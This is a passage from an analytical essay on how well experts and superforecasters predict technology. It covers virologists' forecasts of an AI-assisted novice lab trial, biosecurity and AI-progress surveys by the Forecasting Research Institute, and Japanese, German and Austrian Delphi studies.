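The laboratory trial gives an agency good reason to check a virologist's estimate of novice success before accepting it, but not to remove the virologists from the panel.

### Why the virologists expected too much

No one has tested why the virologists were so far out, so every explanation is conjecture to some extent.

Perhaps the 17 virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. People who know something overestimate how many others know it too, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022) suggest that it may explain why teachers, across subjects and age groups, systematically overestimate what their students know. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, ran three experiments in which people predicted how well uninformed people would do. Participants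 valued extra information even when it lowered their earnings from the task. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. The bias is well documented, but nobody measured it in these virologists.

One result from the trial does not fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The other two core tasks turned out much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. If experts had simply forgotten how hard laboratory work is, we would expect them to have been too optimistic about all three tasks. However, this evidence is about the trial's planners and advisers, and the surveyed virologists may have made different mistakes.

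The virologists may also have pictured the wrong beginners. The novices they meet are mostly students who chose the subject and have a supervisor nearby. The trial's participants had to work out which materials and equipment to use, and couldn't ask anybody for help. Someone who has watched many students learn these techniques in a summer could reasonably guess 30%, and be right about students with a teacher. A forecaster might also forget to allow for dropouts, but they made little difference. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. Even if all nine successes came from the remaining 128, their success rate was only 7%.

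Errors that compound across tasks could explain the rest of the error. Suppose a forecaster thinks a novice has a 67% chance of completing each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is then 0.67³, or 30%. If the true figure for each task is 40%, the chance is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The real tasks were neither equally hard nor independent, but the example shows how a moderate error about each step becomes a large error about the whole. Superforecasters may be more used to breaking a question into steps, but the survey doesn't show whether they did so here.

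The trial's planners were closer to this experiment than anyone and still assumed success rates that were much too high. Planning figures aren't quite forecasts, since researchers also use them to decide how large a study has to be, but Hong and colleagues say that completion rates were well below what they had anticipated. They recommend a larger pilot study, which may be better advice than finding a different kind of expert. Virologists know viruses and biosecurity experts know how biology could do harm, but this question was about beginners using chatbots without supervision. Adding someone who teaches introductory laboratory classes might not help either, because teachers also overestimate their students.

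### A written test that AI passed early

In an earlier survey by the same institute, specialists and generalists made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, summarises the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters ("superforecasters"). Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate.

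For one question, participants predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about troubleshooting virology experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared the model o3 with the teams and found that it had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

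Choosing between specialists and generalists would not have helped an agency here, because both groups put the date around 2030 or later. A mixed panel would also have been about five years late, and because the two groups agreed, the agency could not have detected the error from their answers.

### Too slow on paper, too fast at the bench

Within about a year, panels of experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work. The two surveys had different panels, so the same people may not have made both errors.

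The order of events may explain part of the difference. The first panel answered before o3's result, but the second answered after it, when AI's high scores in biology were well known. Some forecasters may have overcorrected for that surprise and expected too much. METR says the trial suggests that current AI poses less risk than most experts had concluded from the benchmark results alone, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

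The two questions also measured different things. A written test measures what a model can do by itself when an expert has written the question. In the trial, a beginner had to notice a problem, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices who used models for written and computer tasks, so it falls between the two. These novices were about four times as accurate as novices without models, but less accurate than the models working alone. So beginners did not get the full benefit of the models' ability even when there was no practical work to do.

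The laboratory trial gives some idea of how that happens. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something that is hard to describe. The people who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot an incorrect answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

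The models often gave bad advice, which was an obstacle for the novices in addition to their lack of manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one core task, 60 people in the group with models got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 had followed a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore be as high as 41%, although some of those with bad plans might have failed anyway.

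Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, so forecasters who expected AI to help novices greatly may have been wrong mainly about the date. A forecaster who blamed the failures entirely on novices' poor manual skills would expect little improvement from better models, but reading the transcripts would give them reason to expect more. Judging whether manual skill or the models' mistakes mattered more requires detailed knowledge of laboratory work, which a good forecasting record can't replace.

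Each surprise had a useful base rate. AI had repeatedly beaten forecasts on earlier written tests, which was a reason to forecast a date earlier than 2030. Experiments usually find smaller effects than people predict, as DellaVigna and Vivalt show, which was a reason to lower the forecast for novices with AI. The right comparison is much easier to choose after the event, but an agency could at least ask its panel separately about AI's performance on written tests and its effect on novices in the laboratory, instead of asking in general how capable AI will be at biology. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far written tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Even the laboratory trial left much of that gap unmeasured, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

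### From laboratory skill to the chance of an epidemic

In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team on the written test. The superforecasters' results were similar. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

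The question was about 2028, and one year without such an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between 0.3% and 1.5%. An epidemic that year would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but investigators might never agree on whether people had caused it.

It is possible to check whether the estimates fit together. Let p be the chance that AI passes the written test in time, and q the yearly risk if it doesn't. Then

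0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q.

Since q can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. If p is 10%, q is about 0.17%. This is consistent with a panel that expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The equation should hold exactly for one person's estimates, but it may not for a group's medians. Although the panel's numbers were consistent, it was wrong about p.

A second check is whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the panel's answers implied a risk much nearer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. Yet the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3% in the survey about the laboratory trial, which the institute began after o3's result. The two surveys had different samples, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the figure. Perhaps the new respondents didn't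 know about the test result, or perhaps they thought passing a written test mattered less than the first panel had supposed. A government that had planned its response around the jump to 1.5% would have found that the next panel did not put the risk that high.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This group started slightly lower than the rest, but the difference was tiny compared with the spread of estimates in the full sample, where the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. As in the tournament, accuracy on questions whose answers could be checked was little help in choosing between estimates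 of a rare disaster.

The small change was reasonable. Unskilled people with chatbots are only one possible source of a human-caused epidemic, and the survey's definition also included laboratory accidents. When the researchers asked about a hypothetical future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the median risk estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

The trial also didn't settle the argument among specialists. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with colleagues who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse. The trial doesn't refute them. Nine of its 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks with very little instruction, and a security agency has to worry more about the few who succeed than about the typical beginner.

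After seeing the results, the forecasters converged. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed, with the middle half of the answers between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030 the median was 11%. They may have stayed too close to the 5.2% they had just seen, which came from models that were already out of date. A repeat with newer models would test this. If those models give novices much better advice, both specialists and superforecasters will again have been too slow to anticipate AI progress.

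## Four professions and a group of superforecasters predict AI progress

Virologists and biosecurity experts gave different forecasts of the laboratory trial, so an agency's estimate would have depended on which specialists it asked. The choice of profession seems to matter much less for forecasts of AI progress. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed people from four professions, superforecasters and members of the public about AI roughly once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

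*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, mostly from think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. The institute looked for experts a government would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and economists who study AI. It pays them about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster 90 minutes.

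As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts were volunteers. Compared with those invited, those who responded were more likely to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a top AI laboratory (8% versus 18%). The institute gave more weight to the underrepresented groups to correct for this, which barely changed the main results. But laboratory staff who agree to fill in monthly surveys may think differently from colleagues who refuse, and weighting cannot correct for that.

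### How little the professions differed

Murphy and colleagues compared the professions on 14 questions where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another. Most questions covered several dates or levels of confidence, which produced 68 forecasts. Comparing all six pairs of professions on each forecast gave 408 comparisons, and 32 of them (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers conclude that the professions did not differ systematically, despite the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic.

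The tests could easily have missed small differences. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 industry professionals and 60 economists answered the second survey. With groups of that size, a test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap as large as the average gap between experts and the public. That average gap is modest. In a random pairing of one expert with one member of the public, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

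Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers, which were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The median expert thought driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

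Individuals disagreed far more than professions did. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. An agency could therefore get a wide range of opinions by picking ten people from a single profession.

Replacing five computer scientists on a panel with economists would leave the average forecast much the same. If the two professions have the same typical forecast, they also share whatever error it contains, so the replacement would leave that error unchanged.

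The result may not apply to fields further from AI. All four professions work on AI, and the institute showed everyone the same background figures with each question, which probably brought their answers closer together. A toxicologist or a historian might give a different forecast, though not necessarily a better one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the fourth survey, people who agreed on AI's effects often disagreed deeply about why. Some attributed the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn enough to pay for the data centres. A panel could use such arguments to find risks even if they didn't change its average forecast.

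### Superforecasters catch up

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on several important questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth survey, from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel's members would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the three-year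 gap between the groups is small compared with the experts' uncertainty.

The institute also repeated a question from the first survey, about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups halved in nine months. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

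Superforecasters may have revised more because they respond faster to new evidence, or because their estimates started lower and had more room to rise. The institute considers the forecasting question too subjective to resolve, so no outcome will show whether either group revised by the right amount. The change does show the risk of applying a fixed correction to a group's forecasts. An agency that had concluded from the tournament that superforecasters were too cautious about AI, and always raised their estimates, would have been correcting for a difference from the experts that had largely disappeared.

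### The forecasts and the results

The forecasts for three questions about AI's abilities can already be partly compared with what happened, and there is an early score for a fourth, FrontierMath. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, first three tiers, by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 29% by August 2025 |
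| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | Experts 10%, other groups similar | AI-assisted solutions to two problems by November 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |

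FrontierMath is a set of unpublished math problems written by mathematicians. The institute's question covers the first three of its four tiers of difficulty, and the best model had solved 19% when the institute asked it. 23% of the experts predicted a score of 90% or more by 2030, compared with 6% of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the record on these tiers had risen to 29% by August 2025, but that is too early to judge the forecasts for 2030.

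The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved when the panel answered the survey in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found in collaboration with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code that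 a computer can check. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

For the forecasting question to resolve as "yes", the Clay Institute must also report a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. That condition could matter for Navier–Stokes, since the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the combined work of mathematicians and AI models. Many of the panellists who gave low forecasts relied on the rule that at least two years must pass between publication and the award of the prize. The question requires a report of a solution, not an award, so some of them may have misjudged the criteria as well as the technology.

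However the question is formally resolved, AI produced in 2026 what the typical member of every group had considered very unlikely before 2028, so mixing the groups would not have helped. Choosing the right individuals would have, because a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 3% or less for 2027, while a tenth gave 44.5% or more. If the question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 3% will receive a Brier score of 0.94 and one of 44.5% will receive 0.31, where lower is better. One question isn't enough to identify who has lasting skill, but the panel will continue for at least three years, and the institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate members.

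The written explanations also show that different kinds of expertise, here knowledge of the mathematical problems and knowledge of unreleased AI systems, can support opposite forecasts. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative work at all. Several of the more optimistic panellists cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might do so within 18 months. A rival company announced a solution after 20 months. However, laboratory leaders are not reliable forecasters in general. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, had predicted that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

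LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI on difficult programming problems. The experts' median forecasts, from November and December 2025, were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. The score is therefore a rough measure of ability. But under the rules of the question the result can't be lower than 33%, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least 19 percentage points too low, and a larger panel with the same median would have made the same error.

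The forecasts of task length look better so far. METR measures tasks by how long they take human experts. The AI record was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, 18 minutes below the experts' and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. The groups differed more on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

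On the Millennium Prize and programming questions, the experts underestimated AI progress, as both groups in the 2022 tournament had on AI benchmarks. These questions are not a fair sample of the survey, because surprisingly fast progress can settle a question early, while surprisingly slow progress can't be confirmed until the deadline. The experts may not show the same error on questions about how widely people will use AI.

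### A vote share reported as a probability

A panel's answers are easy to misread, and the institute itself misread one about the overall speed of AI progress. The first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human workers. Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of progress. On average, the experts said that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

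The two are not the same. Consider three people who all answer 23%:

- One expects the panel to be unanimous and thinks there is a 23% chance that it will choose the rapid scenario.
- Another thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress, in which case 95% of the panel would recognise it. Otherwise, 15% would still choose that scenario. The expected share is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%.
- The third is certain that the panel will split, with exactly 23% choosing the rapid scenario, and gives no chance to a majority for it.

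Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to the wording, and the institute revised both the post and the report. A writer called titotal published a fuller explanation of the error. The revision corrects the description of the result, but it can't recover the probabilities the experts would have given if asked. The AGI question in the eighth survey avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, although the outcome still depends on the panel's opinion.

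The scenarios are also open to criticism. The slow one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, though Murphy and colleagues describe it as a plateau close to current abilities. Anyone who expected less than this in 2030 had no scenario to choose.

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment argues that another of the institute's summaries, a post about the fifth survey, left out the nuance of the full results on when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but a government that reads only a panel's headline number should check what question the panel answered.

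### Forecasts of harm

Benchmark scores and mathematical proofs measure what AI can do, but the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered the damage it might cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than experts about human extinction, but here they were slightly more worried about a far smaller disaster. The experts' figure combines the four professions, so it doesn't show whether economists and computer scientists judge harm alike.

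For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the institute asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. The experts' medians were:

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An error about AI's abilities therefore carries over into the estimate of risk. If a panellist shares these medians, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds about 0.4 percentage points to their estimate of the risk by 2050. If all four professions underestimate the speed of progress, they will probably all underestimate the risk too, unless they also overestimate how dangerous rapid progress would be, which nobody can check against a benchmark.

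The cybercrime forecasts can be tested sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025. The median expert predicted losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the predictions were $46 billion and $70 billion. Investigators can check the annual totals against these forecasts, but they would still have to work out how much of any increase was due to AI.

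## National technology Delphis and a French nuclear energy panel

An estimate of the harm from a new technology usually depends on how soon and how widely people will use it. Some governments have asked large panels about this. Japan has run a national Delphi on science and technology about every five years since 1971, and Germany and Austria ran their own in the 1990s. These surveys asked more about opportunities than dangers, and they had hundreds or thousands of respondents instead of ten. But the respondents ranged from leading specialists to people with moderate knowledge of a topic, so an analyst can compare answers across levels of expertise.

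Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian surveys to study the old dispute over whether such forecasts should rest on top experts or on a broader base of less specialised ones. The less specialised participants were still professionals, not members of the public, and they were not chosen for their forecasting records. The comparison is therefore mainly between greater and lesser depth of expertise.

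### How the panellists graded themselves

Germany reused the questionnaire from Japan's fifth survey, which had more than 1,000 topics. Austria wrote its own, a process described in *Das ExpertInnen-Delphi* (Aichholzer, 2002). Working groups of 14 to 23 members in seven fields, such as organic food, transport and medical technology for older people, drew up 271 statements about innovations in which Austria might lead the world within 15 years. One concerned biosensors that detect allergens in the air and could warn people with asthma. The organisers sent the statements to 3,750 other people, of whom 1,638 answered the first round and 1,127 the second.

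For every statement, respondents graded their own knowledge on the scale used in Austrian schools, from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). They used the same scale to grade how novel and important the innovation was and how likely Austria was to achieve it in time. They also judged whether Austria could lead in research, in putting the innovation into practice or in making money from it, and whether the innovation was desirable. The analysts discarded answers from people who graded their knowledge 4 or 5. Because respondents graded their knowledge separately for each statement, an engineer could count as a top expert on electric motors but be excluded from the results for traffic planning.

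The organisers also wanted a balance of researchers, companies, and public bodies and interest groups, including consumers and campaigners. Aichholzer explains that they hoped this mix would counteract both vested interests and the narrow view that comes with specialisation.

### Why specialists might be too hopeful

Tichy found that the more people said they knew about an innovation, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave themselves the top grade for knowledge, people in business were more optimistic than academics and officials, especially about whether an innovation would be achieved, how novel it was and who could profit from it. Tichy attributes this to personal involvement and to neglect of the problems of putting an innovation into practice and getting others to adopt it.

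Two details fit the explanation. The top experts' optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, such as new ways of running adult education. The main obstacle to such innovations is often getting people to change what they do. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, whose technology assessment institute ran the survey, respondents as a whole had some doubts about whether organisational innovations could be carried out. The gap in optimism between the top experts and the other respondents was therefore widest where the others were sceptical.

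Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues (1994), in *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, had already warned that specialists involved in a development tend to give optimistic estimates. They concluded that a survey should also include well-informed specialists who do not work in the area. An agency could do this without giving up much depth of expertise, for example by appointing a molecular biologist who understands a gene-editing technique but has no patent on it and no grant to develop it.

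Another explanation is possible, however, because respondents graded both themselves and the innovations. Anyone who grades generously would look both more expert and more optimistic. In an earlier analysis, *Marktnischen mit Chancen auf österreichische Themenführerschaft* (Tichy, 2000), scientists gave above-average grades to their own knowledge and to the novelty and importance of the innovations. Tichy did not think the innovations were especially novel and took their grades as a sign of low standards.

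Generous grading can't easily explain the rest of the pattern. Business people were more positive than scientists about the commercial prospects, while the remaining respondents, mostly officials, were the most positive about whether the innovations were desirable. Each group seemed to rate its own part of the work favorably. A respondent's field mattered less. Tichy found no significant differences between the seven fields in how respondents rated innovations, though the comparison is loose because each field rated its own list. Still, it suggests that ten people from ten fields could all be too hopeful if they all work on the technology, and that varying their employers and their stake in it may help more than varying their fields.

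Tichy therefore recommends a fair mixture of experts with different levels and kinds of knowledge and different affiliations. Tichy still considers self-rating a suitable way to select experts, and prefers large Delphis to small panels of specialists.

### When optimism is an error

Being more optimistic than other people is a mistake only if events fall short of the forecast. Suppose a panel forecasts when a gene-editing technique will come into routine use. The top specialists' average answer is 2030 and the less specialised respondents' is 2036, so a panel with equal numbers of each would average 2033. The table shows each forecast's error under three hypothetical outcomes.

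| Year of routine use | Top specialists (2030) | Less specialised (2036) | Equal mix (2033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 years too late | 8 years too late | 5 years too late |
| 2033 | 3 years too early | 3 years too late | Correct |
| 2040 | 10 years too early | 4 years too early | 7 years too early |

In the first case the optimists were right, and mixing made the forecast worse than theirs. In the last case mixing helped, but a panel with no top specialists would have done better still. Tichy's comparison of the two groups can't show which case applies, because that depends on what happened afterwards.

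### Japan checks its old forecasts

Japan has the longest record. For *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), groups of experts went back to the topics in the country's first five surveys and judged whether each had been fully realised, partly realised or not realised. About 70% had come true at least in part. IFENG's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), from a Japanese research institute that studied the same surveys, gives the results roughly 20 years after each one:

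| Survey | Year of review | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

These percentages alone don't measure accuracy, because a panel can also be right that a technology will take 30 years. Yokoo says the reviewers did not compare forecast years with actual ones, since it is often hard to say when a technology arrived. A rough comparison is possible for the fifth survey. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, by NISTEP, the Japanese government institute that ran it, reports that respondents expected about 80% of the topics to come true between 2001 and 2010. By the end of 2009, 10% had come true in full and another 58% in part. The panel was only a little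 too optimistic if partial success counts, but wrong about most of the list if it doesn't.

A lot therefore depends on the reviewers' standards. By 2009 they had already classed an AI technology that imitates the brain's thought process and an explanation of the neurobiology of human emotion as partly realised. The reviewers were experts from the panels of a later survey in the same series. If specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own area, as Tichy found, they may also be lenient when they judge whether it has happened.

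The first review may overstate the success rate for another reason. NISTEP says the review covered 530 of the 644 topics from 1971, and it seems to have included topics forecast for 1992 or later only if they had already come true.

Topics in the later surveys were harder to realise in full, so the fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that later panels were worse. IFENG classified 24.2% of the first survey's topics as short-term forecasts, but only 1.7% of the fifth's. Topics in the later surveys were also more often about how widely people would use a technology, and reviewers tended to judge such topics partly realised.

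### Too early in energy, too late in biology

The Japanese panels made errors in both directions, and some of their forecast dates kept moving later. Each new panel thought a way to prevent the spread of cancer cells in the body was about 15 to 20 years away. In the 1977 survey, the panel expected it by 1993. The next three surveys each produced two dates because two fields answered the question. Those dates were 1999 or 2003, then 2002 or 2005, then 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2009, the panel expected the method to exist by 2023 and to reach general clinical use by 2032.

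Yet between 20% and 30% of the topics that panels had expected only after the review date had already come true at least in part. The sixth survey's forecast for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the respondents had answered. Yokoo blames the method as well as the experts, because a Delphi reports the median and so can hide a far-sighted minority.

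The direction of the error depended on the field. In the life sciences, the fifth survey had 46 topics that respondents expected only after 2010, and reviewers judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics were realised early. Energy and transport had low realisation rates overall, which fits the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts predicted faster progress in climate technology than occurred.

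An agency that had read only Tichy might move its specialists' forecast dates a few years later. The Japanese record doesn't support doing this for a gene-editing technique, and the change could make the forecasts less accurate. The evidence is modest, because the biology developments that arrived early were mostly only partly realized, but it is a reason not to apply the same correction to every technology.

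### What the failures had in common

Yokoo also lists why topics failed, which partly tests Tichy's explanation. Technical problems were the most frequent cause overall, and accounted for more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health. If experts mainly overlooked adoption, most failures should have come from cost, lack of demand or public resistance. Cost was, however, a major problem in energy, transport and construction. Respondents to the fifth survey had foreseen technical constraints on 83% of the topics and cost constraints on 32%, according to NISTEP, but they may have underestimated these obstacles.

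In about 30% of the failed forecasts from the fourth and fifth surveys, another technology had made the expected technology unnecessary. The panels had forecast memory cards read by light for digital books, car navigation based on a fibre-optic gyrocompass, and a worldwide version of ISDN, an early digital telephone network. A specialist in one of these could have been right about every technical step and still missed the competing technology. Someone from a neighbouring field might have noticed it, which is a reason to include several fields on a panel. However, no one has checked whether the broader-minded respondents did notice.

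Public resistance and other social problems were less common causes of failure, but some of the examples are close to what a risk panel would discuss. The fifth survey forecast that by 2006 there would be standards for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, and that such organisms would be in practical use to clean up pollution. It also forecast a working method for disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste by 2009. Reviewers blamed social problems for both failures.

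None of the Japanese reviews separates top specialists from other respondents, so they can't show whether the less specialised would have done better. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, analyse the fifth survey and conclude, contrary to Tichy, that expert-only groups would make it more reliable. But most of the forecast dates were still years away in 1997, so they could not have compared most of the forecasts with outcomes.

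Both conclusions could be correct, because experts may vary less in their individual errors but share a larger bias towards optimism. Among 2,000 respondents, individual errors almost cancel out, so a difference in bias matters more. Among ten people, experts' greater consistency might outweigh some extra optimism.

### Other reasons why forecasts fail or succeed

Poor working conditions can spoil any panel's estimates. Britain launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994 to connect public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life, according to POST, the British parliament's science office. The Royal Society criticised the exceptionally tight timetable, which pressed panels to reach conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data. The organisers briefed panels poorly, and the panels did too little work on alternative futures. Brandes (2009) assessed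 such estimates years later in *The UK technology foresight programme*. Errors in them may come from the hurry as much as from the choice of experts.

Some forecasts also help to bring about what they predict. Aichholzer calls the Austrian survey a "decision Delphi", meant to coordinate many small decisions instead of merely predicting their result. Many respondents would make those decisions themselves. The Austrian Academy of Sciences reports that the results directly influenced new support for cleaner production, and that most of the research centres chosen under a later funding programme were in fields the survey had found promising. If those innovations succeeded, the optimists would look accurate partly because the government had acted on their optimism. This makes the experts' accuracy as hard to judge as it is when a warning prevents the accident it predicts.

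### Specialists are slower to join the consensus

Panellists in a Delphi can revise their answers, so the mix of people recruited may not be the mix that determines the final forecast. Blind and Cuhls (2001), in *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien*, studied Germany's next survey, Delphi '98, which covered more than 1,000 statements in 12 fields of technology. More expert respondents were less likely to agree with the average answer. In most fields, less expert respondents were also more likely to drop out before the second round.

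Together, these tendencies pull a mixed panel towards its specialists. Take a first round in which 30 top specialists forecast 2030 and 70 others forecast 2036. The mean is 2034.2. In the second round the specialists keep their answer, while the others move halfway to the mean, to 2035.1, and 20 of them don't reply. The new mean is

(30 × 2030 + 50 × 2035.1) / 80 ≈ 2033.2.

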